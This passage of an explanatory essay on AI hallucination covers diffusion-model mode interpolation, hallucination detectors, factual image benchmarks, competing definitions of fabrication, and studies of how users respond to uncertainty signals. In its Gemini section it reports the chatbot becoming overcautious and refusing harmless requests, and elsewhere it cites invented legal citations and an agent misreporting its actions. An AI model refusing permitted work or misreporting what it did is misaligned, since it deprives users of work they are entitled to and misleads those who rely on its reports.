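where $\epsilon$ is zero or vanishingly small. In other words, a hallucination is something that the process behind the training data would practically never produce.

They demonstrated this with black-and-white pictures of simple shapes, each 64 pixels square and divided into three columns. The left column could contain a triangle, the middle a square and the right a pentagon, each with a probability of one half, so no training picture contained two of the same shape. Yet about 5 per cent of the pictures from a diffusion program trained on this set did.

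To find the cause, the researchers used data they could analyse exactly. They trained a program on 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest clusters, so real data would almost never include it. The researchers then used the program to generate 100 million numbers, and some fell in the gaps between clusters. They called this "mode interpolation", where a mode is a cluster of similar training examples.

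It happens because of how a diffusion program removes noise. At each step, the program estimates the finished value from the current noisy one. In a simplified case with only two possible values, 1 and 2, and remaining noise of standard deviation $s$, the best estimate from a noisy value $x$ is

$$\hat x_0=1+\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1.5)/s^2}}$$

If $s$ is 0.1, the estimate should jump from about 1.01 to about 1.99 as $x$ crosses the midpoint, going from 1.45 to 1.55. A neural network tends to learn a gentler slope, so near the midpoint it may estimate something like 1.5, and the finished number can end up there. Like the grey pixel, 1.5 is a compromise between two real possibilities.

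The best evidence for this explanation is that the in-between numbers disappeared when Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's output with the exact mathematical function. These numbers also became rarer with more training data, more noise-removal steps, and greater distance between the clusters. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters in a grid, the in-between points fell only between nearest neighbouring clusters.

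The results with shapes are less straightforward. Blending a picture of a high square with one of a low square would give two faint squares, but the program drew two solid ones. The researchers concluded that the blending happens in the network's internal representation. On a two-dimensional map of that representation, pictures with two squares lay between those with a high square and those with a low one. Such maps can distort distances, so this evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with numbers.

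### Extra fingers

Image generators became notorious for drawing hands with too many or too few fingers. One explanation was that hands are complicated, and another was that they are usually small or partly hidden in training photographs. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion program on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background. It still produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight, so small or hidden hands in the training photographs can't be the whole explanation.

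The researchers compare the extra fingers to the second square. The comparison is plausible, but they could not repeat their strongest test on photographs of hands, because nobody knows the exact mathematical function for such photographs. The complexity of hands may still contribute to the extra fingers.

Better support comes from a detector based on the same idea. If a picture is heading into a gap, the program's estimate of the finished picture should keep changing when it ought to have settled. The detector measures how much the estimate varies over a chosen set of $n$ steps:

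$$\mathrm{Hal}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\Big(\hat x_0^{(t)}-\overline{\hat x_0}\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat x_0^{(t)}$ is the estimate at step $t$, and $\overline{\hat x_0}$ is the average of those estimates. A high score suggests a hallucination.

The detector could remove 95 per cent of the bad pictures of shapes while keeping 95 per cent of the good ones. Bad pictures were about 5 per cent of the total, so roughly half the pictures it removed were good. It removed 80 per cent of the bad pictures of hands and kept 81 per cent of the good ones. The researchers had labelled 40 bad hands and 88 good ones, so filtering would reduce the share of bad hands from nearly one in three to about one in ten.

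The detector also helped when the researchers trained a series of programs, each on the previous one's output. Without filtering, the share of pictures with repeated shapes grew rapidly from one program to the next. Removing suspicious pictures before each round of training slowed the growth.

Aithal and colleagues' claim that diffusion models "know when they hallucinate" is too strong. The detector responds to a picture that is slow to settle, so it can miss a false detail that the program settles on quickly. A second track at Glenfinnan could be such a detail, because two-track viaducts are common in real footage.

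The definition also fits the programs in these experiments better than it fits programs that follow prompts. The programs in the experiments only had to produce more pictures like the training set. Someone who asks for a pineapple playing chess wants a picture unlike any in the training data, and by this definition even a picture that matches the request perfectly could be a hallucination.

### Gemini's soldiers and Vikings

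In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. According to Gizmodo (2024), many people were outraged by historically inaccurate pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by Gemini's apparent refusal to generate images of white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests that "should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that people who ask for a particular historical context should "absolutely" get an accurate response.

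Later in the same post, Raghavan called Gemini "a creativity and productivity tool" that might not always be reliable. The two statements set different standards. A picture of a Black Viking could mislead children if it appeared in a school history book, but on a poster for a fantasy film it is a casting choice. A short prompt may not reveal which use the person has in mind. His rule is reasonable for a request for German soldiers in 1943, where the date suggests the user wants a historical picture, but less clear for a request for "a Viking".

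The public also argued about Google's motives. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw an imperfect but good-faith attempt to show variety.

Raghavan also said that hallucinations, in which the AI "just gets things wrong", are a known problem with all language models. But by his own account, the historical pictures resulted largely from how Google had chosen to tune the product. Calling them hallucinations makes that choice harder to see, which is the kind of excuse Naomi Klein and others had complained about.

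### Testing pictures for facts

Researchers have since built tests that compare generated images with the real world. *World-To-Image* (2025) describes one called WISE, which has more than 1,000 prompts in 25 fields of knowledge. Another, I-HallA, explicitly measures "image hallucination". According to *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025), it uses 1,000 sets of multiple-choice questions to check whether generated pictures get facts right, and programs scored better when they looked up information first.

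*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes following the prompt from getting the facts right. The prompt "A red sphere on a table" mainly tests whether a program can draw what the words describe. "A convex lens converges parallel light rays" also requires the rays to meet on the far side of the lens, which the prompt doesn't state. The study uses 1,622 prompts like the second, covering 240 points of knowledge. A language model checks each picture against a list of requirements, and the picture passes only if it meets them all.

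Google's Nano Banana 2 did best. Midjourney V7 made attractive pictures but was among the weaker programs on knowledge, as was Kling Image 3.0 Omni, which is made by the researchers' employer. The programs were generally better at drawing the right objects than at getting labels and relations right, such as which part an arrow points to.

Yu and colleagues also rewrote 240 prompts to state the relevant facts as direct visual instructions, which raised the share of pictures that passed from 27.1 to 40.8 per cent. Some failures therefore came from facts that the program lacked or did not use, but most pictures still failed when the prompt supplied the facts. The true pass rates may be slightly lower, because the language model missed about a fifth of the errors that people found and wrongly flagged fewer than it missed.

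### Diagrams, infographics and maps

Labels and numbers make it hard to argue that a picture claims nothing. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tests programs on 1,300 scientific illustrations from journals. It gives credit for content that the prompt requires and, separately, for useful details that appear in the original illustration but not in the prompt. A third score, precision, measures how much of the generated content has support in either:

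$$\text{precision}=1-\frac{\text{unsupported items}}{\text{supported items}+\text{unsupported items}}$$

| Program | Required content | Useful additions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.664 | 0.334 | 0.703 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.629 | 0.281 | 0.733 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 0.515 | 0.234 | 0.747 |
| Ovis-Image | 0.334 | 0.125 | 0.618 |

GPT Image 2 added the most useful detail, and Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro was the most precise. Ovis-Image added the least useful detail of these four and was also the least precise, so adding more did not always mean inventing more. Text was a particular weakness. GPT Image 2 scored 0.809 for required objects but 0.389 for required text, and its precision for text was 0.479.

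Scoring useful additions separately means that not every unrequested detail counts as a fault, as it does in the strictest tests of summaries. But the original illustration is an imperfect guide to the truth. If a program adds a correct label that the artist left out, the label counts as unsupported.

For infographics, the prompt can supply all the data, so there is less doubt about what the picture should contain. In *IGenBench*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten programs 600 such prompts and checked the results with 5,259 yes-or-no questions. Nano Banana Pro, the best of them, passed 90 per cent of the checks, but only 49 per cent of its infographics passed every check. For the next best program, 12 per cent passed every check.

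The gap exists mostly because each infographic faced nearly nine checks on average. If each check failed independently one time in ten, only about 40 per cent of infographics would pass them all. The programs did best on decoration and titles, and worst on including all the data and drawing it to the right size. One prompt asked for 15 bubbles showing the most visited websites, but Nano Banana Pro drew 16, and a reader would have little reason to count them.

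One remedy is to use code to draw anything that must be exact. The system in *InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator for backgrounds and illustrations, but draws text, numbers and charts with code. It links each factual item to a passage of evidence and leaves out any item without one, which is a form of abstention. When a check fails, it tries to repair only the affected part of the picture.

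InfoAgent got 59 per cent of the IGenBench infographics entirely right, compared with 2 per cent for an ordinary image generator that Li and colleagues tested. On Li and colleagues' own test, which also checks the picture against supplied evidence, only 28.5 per cent of InfoAgent's infographics met every requirement, and repairs accounted for five percentage points of that.

Some of these results may understate what the best programs can do now, since OpenAI released a newer image model in November 2026. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. If one in a thousand were an infographic, that would be 4 million infographics a week.

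Maps can fail just as badly. In July 2026 the US government showed a map of Africa with every country mislabelled at an international AIDS conference, according to CNA's *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026). A Reuters analysis found a watermark indicating that the image came from OpenAI's tools. *State Department Map Incorrectly Labels African Countries at AIDS Conference* (DeFrank, 2026) reports that the department acknowledged the map and called it "an unfortunate error". One map can't show how often image generators mislabel countries, but people could see that this one was wrong without knowing the prompt.

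## Rules for telling useful generation from fabrication

Nobody needed the prompt to see that the State Department's map of Africa was wrong, because its labels were false. But falsehood alone doesn't make something a fabrication. A short story is false almost throughout and nobody minds, while some researchers object to a summary that adds the correct year of an election. People who try to separate useful invention from fabrication have relied on at least four rules, often without stating which one they were using:

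1. The source rule: output counts as fabricated if its source does not support it.
2. The world rule: output counts as fabricated if it is false of the world.
3. The presentation rule: output counts as fabricated if someone presents it as known or recorded when a program guessed it.
4. The reliance rule: output counts as fabricated if someone relies on it without a check.

### A definition that leaves the reference open

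In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the source rule and the world rule in one definition. (This is Emmy Liu of Carnegie Mellon University, not the Liu of *Face Hallucination*.) They begin with an example in which a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

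Liu and her colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world that a user can observe in the output. Anyone who tests for it must first specify three things:

- The reference world, $W$, determines what is true. It can be a document, a database, a web page or a position in a game. Formally, it consists of possible states, possible histories (such as instructions and earlier conversation) and rules about which combinations can occur.
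- The view, $V$, is the part of that world that the model can see.
- The conflict policy, $P$, determines which source prevails when two disagree.

The tester then splits the output $y$ into separate claims, $C(y)$, and gives each a verdict, $T$, of true, false or unknown. An output produced from the input $x$ is a hallucination if at least one claim is false:

$$y \text{ hallucinates}\iff \exists\, c\in C(y):\; T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

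In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that a company's revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A summary gives the same figure but claims the company exceeded expectations. The article is the reference world, so the figure is true and the claim about expectations is false.

In another example, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The reference world is now the real one, but the model must answer from memory, without a document. It names Haruki Murakami, but Jon Fosse won. In a third example, an AI agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. If the agent reports that it is clicking "Submit", it has hallucinated a button.

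By this account, earlier definitions differ mainly in their reference world, which is the source text for a translation, the photograph for a caption, and the facts for a chatbot. The tester can resolve the Holmes puzzle by deciding whether the passage or the real world takes precedence.

The definition also makes some tests easier to mark. "White can capture Black's queen in one move" is false if a pawn blocks the way, and a computer given the position and the rules can check this. Liu and colleagues built HalluWorld, a set of such tests based on chess, simple grid worlds and computer terminals. These tests don't need human judges, who agreed poorly when marking hallucinations in brain scans.

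The definition fits earlier ones less well than Liu and her colleagues suggest. The article about Zac Goldsmith did not give the year of the election, so "2016" would naturally be judged "unknown", and a summary containing it would not hallucinate. Yet Maynez and colleagues counted such additions as hallucinations. A tester could count anything the article omits as false, but would then have to label the correct year "false". It is better to treat each line of a summary as a claim about the article, because "the article gives the year as 2016" really is false. The result then depends on how the tester words the claims, which Liu and her colleagues leave to the test's designer.

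The formula also conflicts with their explanation of it. They reserve "hallucination" for mistaken beliefs about the reference world, and exclude errors by a model that may know it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. But the formula depends only on the output. If a sales assistant claims a feature that its own information rules out, it is hallucinating by the formula, but perhaps not by the explanation.

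### Fiction and enlarged faces

The paper's other fictional example is Freedonia, the country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A user asks for its capital as if it were a real place, and a search finds a document stating that Freedonia is fictional and has no capital. The model answers "Freedstadt" and adds that the country has two million people. If the policy is that documents override the user's premise, the claim about the capital is false and the claim about the population is unknown.

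This deals with questions about fiction, but not with requests for it. If the user had asked for a story set in Freedonia, "The capital of Freedonia is Freedstadt" would be fine. The tester could treat the story as its own reference world, so that the only errors are contradictions, such as a widow whose husband turns up alive without explanation. Or the tester could decide that a story makes no claims about the world, so there is nothing to mark. Either approach gives a sensible result, but somebody must first recognise the text as a story, because the formula has no step for doing so.

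Enlarged pictures cause a similar difficulty. The scanner described earlier records only the average of two pixels, 50, when their true values are 30 and 70, and a program restores them as 80 and 20. The claim that the left pixel is brighter is false if the reference world is the original picture, but unknown if it is the scanner's reading. Similarly, PULSE's portrait of a white man contains no false claims if the reference is the pixelated photograph, but many if it is Barack Obama. With the original as the reference, almost every enlargement is a hallucination, because even one wrong eyelash counts as a false claim. To avoid this, the tester has to decide which features of a picture count as claims.

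Labelling the portrait an estimate doesn't settle whether it is a fabrication either. Liu and colleagues exclude "X is likely true" from their definition because nothing could show it to be false. They include "X is 70 per cent likely to be true", although a single case can't refute it. Testing such a claim requires checking many like it to see whether about 70 per cent are right.

*FixAnything* (2026), which describes a program for cleaning up computer renderings of three-dimensional scenes, uses a much simpler test. It calls all content that the model has to invent "hallucination" and considers it useful, treating it as a failure "only when it contradicts the existing observations". That is reasonable for a virtual tour, where the viewer only wants the invented parts to look plausible. It is not reasonable for a photograph of a suspect, because the white stranger that PULSE generated would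 pass the test.

### Assertion, fiction and photographs

The presentation rule assumes that a chatbot can present something as a fact, which philosophers call asserting it. A person can say a sentence without asserting it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" merely to test a microphone. Storytellers don't assert their sentences either. In *Telling Tales*, Eagle calls these sentences "pseudo-assertions" and argues that they are best understood as make-believe.

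Williams and Bayne observe that people who worry about hallucination already assume that some of a chatbot's output presents things as facts, since they worry less about false statements in a story the user asked for. Several philosophers nevertheless deny that chatbots assert anything. In *AI assertion* (2025), Butlin and Viebahn hold that an asserter must produce output whose function is to describe the world, and that others must be able to sanction the asserter. Some chatbots may meet the first condition, but they fail the second because losing credibility does not harm them. Butlin and Viebahn compare them to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints but that nobody can punish.

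In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and that users treat it as a prop in a game of make-believe. He borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which natural cracks in a rock spell out "Once upon a time there were three bears". A reader could enjoy that story even though nobody wrote it. Make-believe can also teach people facts. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can learn that the town of Crotone is on the arch, and in Mallory's view people can learn from chatbots in a similar way.

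Williams and Bayne take a position in between, that chatbots are partway to asserting things. They compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day, who is partway to asserting that she went to the zoo, though in different respects from a chatbot. They reject the idea that a chatbot merely speaks for its owner, as a child sent to buy flour speaks for her father, because usually nobody has endorsed the particular sentence it produces. That idea works better for a chatbot that answers a company's customers, like the one whose invented fare rule cost Air Canada money.

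The presentation rule does not depend on whether an AI can believe or assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses why an airport announcement should count as an assertion if an employee makes it but not if a computer does. A passenger who hears that the gate has changed will walk to the new gate in either case. *Chatbot Apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes hallucinations as outputs that "look like assertions" but have no connection to the truth. That resemblance was enough to mislead Steven Schwartz, who trusted a case name and a page number from ChatGPT.

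Like a thermometer, a photograph asserts nothing, but people trust it because what it shows depends on what was in front of the camera. If the man had had a scar, the photograph would show it. In an enlarged portrait, only the coarse pattern of light and dark depends on his face in this way. If his eyelashes had been different but had averaged to the same greys, the enlargement would have been identical.

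Under the presentation rule, a detail can therefore count as guessed to the extent that it would have been the same even if the fact had been different.

### Seven cases

In this table, "yes" means that the output counts as fabricated by that rule.

| Case | Source does not support it | False of the world | Guess presented as known or recorded | Someone relies on it unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
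| Hallucinated face, shown as an estimate | Yes | Yes, in some details | No | No |
| The same face, shown as evidence | Yes | Yes, in some details | Yes | Yes, unless other evidence confirms it |
| Colourised photograph, labelled as colourised | Yes | Wherever a colour is wrong | No | No |
| Untested protein design | No source to compare | Unknown | No | No |
| True but unsupported line in a summary | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the reader doesn't look it up |
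| Invented citation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a lawyer files it unread |
| Short story | No source to compare | Yes | No | No |

The source rule and the world rule cannot separate the two faces, because they consist of exactly the same pixels. Most people would still tell them apart, because one picture is a suggestion and the other might help to convict somebody. The word "estimate" helps only partly because, like the defence's disclosure in the Puloka case, it doesn't show which details the camera recorded.

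A colourised photograph counts as fabricated under the source rule even if the colours happen to be right, because a grey picture doesn't determine them. That seems too harsh for a picture in a family album. A label works unusually well here, since everyone knows that the camera recorded the light and dark and the program added the colours. But if a historian identifies a regiment from the colour of a sleeve, the "no" in the last column becomes a "yes".

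Nobody can apply the world rule to the protein until a laboratory has tested the design. A sequence of amino acids is not true or false, but the prediction that it will fold into a certain shape can be. Under this rule, the designs that failed in David Baker's laboratory became fabrications only after testing, although nobody had claimed that they would work.

The summary line is the hardest case for the presentation rule because it counts as fabricated even though it is true. It counts because the correct "2016" looks no different from an invented detail. Similarly, if a chatbot invented a page number that happened to lead to a suitable case, the lawyer who used it would merely have been lucky. Calling the line fabricated would be less justified if the program had reliably learned the year from other articles. The only fault would then be presenting the year as part of this article.

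The invented citation counts as fabricated under all four rules, but under the reliance rule it counts only because Schwartz filed it. If he had looked up *Varghese*, found nothing and deleted it, the citation would not count as fabricated under that rule, though the case would be just as fictitious. The reliance rule is therefore better for identifying danger than for identifying fabrication.

The world rule plainly gives the wrong result for the short story. One could try to fix this by silently adding "in the story" to every sentence, which makes the sentences true, but Eagle finds problems with that approach and prefers to treat storytelling as make-believe. If someone removes the title and circulates the story as news, the presentation rule's result correctly changes to "yes".

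The presentation rule comes closest to ordinary judgement in these cases, but it has two weaknesses. A company could try to satisfy it with a notice that everything its chatbot produces may be wrong. Such a notice is useless unless it helps the user tell the guesses from the rest. The rule also misses errors copied from a source. A program that accurately summarises an article containing a misprinted figure has not guessed anything, but its readers still need the world rule to find out the figure is wrong.

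### What designers would have to do

The source rule requires a chatbot to provide evidence that a reader can inspect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers to which users had replied, mostly from conversations between 2023 and 2025. About 32 per cent of the answers appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address, a ratio of 24 to 1. In a small check, about a third of the supposed appeals to authority were misclassified, so the real ratio may be nearer 16 to 1. Some links may also have disappeared when the conversations were saved. Even so, many answers sounded sourced without giving the user anything to check.

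An image program needs to be told which parts of its input to leave unchanged. *FixAnything* lets the user mark the clean frames of a video. Without those marks, the program sometimes invented content over clean frames, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 decibels.

The world rule leads designers towards web search, testing and abstention. By Liu and colleagues' formula, a program that always declines to answer never hallucinates, but they acknowledge that this is not enough. If an agent is asked to pay a bill and admits it can't find the "Submit" button, it makes no false claim but doesn't complete the task.

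The presentation rule requires programs to mark their guesses. For pictures, a common method is to produce several versions and map where they disagree. *FixAnything* ran its program five times on each scene. Sky and ground came out much the same every time, while buildings varied. The most consistent quarter of the pixels scored 25.7 decibels for accuracy and the least consistent quarter scored 14.4, which means its squared error was about 13 times as large. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025) instead produces a mask showing which regions of an enlargement a viewer can trust.

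Agreement between versions does not prove that they are right. *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that the versions vary only within what the model has learned, so all of them may miss anatomy that differs from the training data.

The ultrasound paper also describes a way to put the warning into the picture. The method builds one image by taking each pixel at random from one of the versions. The image looks normal where the versions agree and should look grainy where they differ. Unlike a separate map, the grain would still be there in a screenshot.

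Applying the reliance rule is mostly up to users and institutions, but designers can make checking easier. For example, a legal research tool could show the cited decision beside each citation and block the export of any citation that doesn't lead to a decision.

### Whether people heed the signals

Designers tend to assume that users will act on these signals. *Uncertainty Estimation for Super-Resolution using ESRGAN* (2024) presents its maps as a way for people to decide, region by region, whether to trust an enlarged picture. The experiments on text suggest that a warning can have the opposite effect.

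Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

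| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, and shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. Perhaps unshaded words looked as though somebody had approved them. Scores for each step made people check less, with the estimated chance that someone would click a link falling from 56 to 32 per cent. Elsewhere, the paper gives lower figures for the same group, so the direction of this change is more certain than its size.

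The uncertainty scores may be part of the problem. The researchers deliberately used ordinary methods, which often give high confidence to wrong answers, and changing how a poor score is displayed can't make it informative. The answers also came from GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and a better-calibrated model might have helped people more.

The wording of a warning also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. This complicates Bender and Inie's campaign against human-like language, since the more human-like phrase worked better.

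Outside the laboratory, hedging seems to make little difference. Biswas and Lin sorted users' replies into those that accepted an answer, asked for support or disputed it. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, requests for support were about 10 per cent more likely relative to acceptance, and disputes about 4 per cent more likely. Hedging may also be more common on questions users would have checked anyway, and the records don't show what they looked up elsewhere. References can actively mislead users. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users tend to trust answers that contain references even when the references are fabricated.

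Doctors respond to uncertainty maps, at least when they correct outlines of organs. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, had four oncologists correct a program's outlines for 35 patients, and again at least four weeks later with a coloured map of the program's uncertainty. The second time, they made half as many changes in the areas of lowest uncertainty, and three of them worked 14 to 33 per cent faster. They had seen the same patients before, which may explain some of the speed. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors trusted the program more when they had information about its uncertainty (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 without it), and took about 39 seconds per review instead of 45.

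Less checking helps only if the map correctly shows where the program is reliable. The oncologists' study reported, as one drawback, that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to correct anything outside the coloured area. A false blood vessel that appears in every version of a restored scan would also fall outside that area. The doctors in the study could compare each outline with the scan beneath it, but a radiologist looking at a restored scan has no better picture to consult.

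Abstention is the most noticeable signal, but users don't always accept it. Biswas and Lin found that in information-seeking conversations, the odds of a dispute rather than acceptance were nearly three times as high after a refusal. Their figure covers all refusals, including safety refusals, so it doesn't show how people react to a plain "I don't know".
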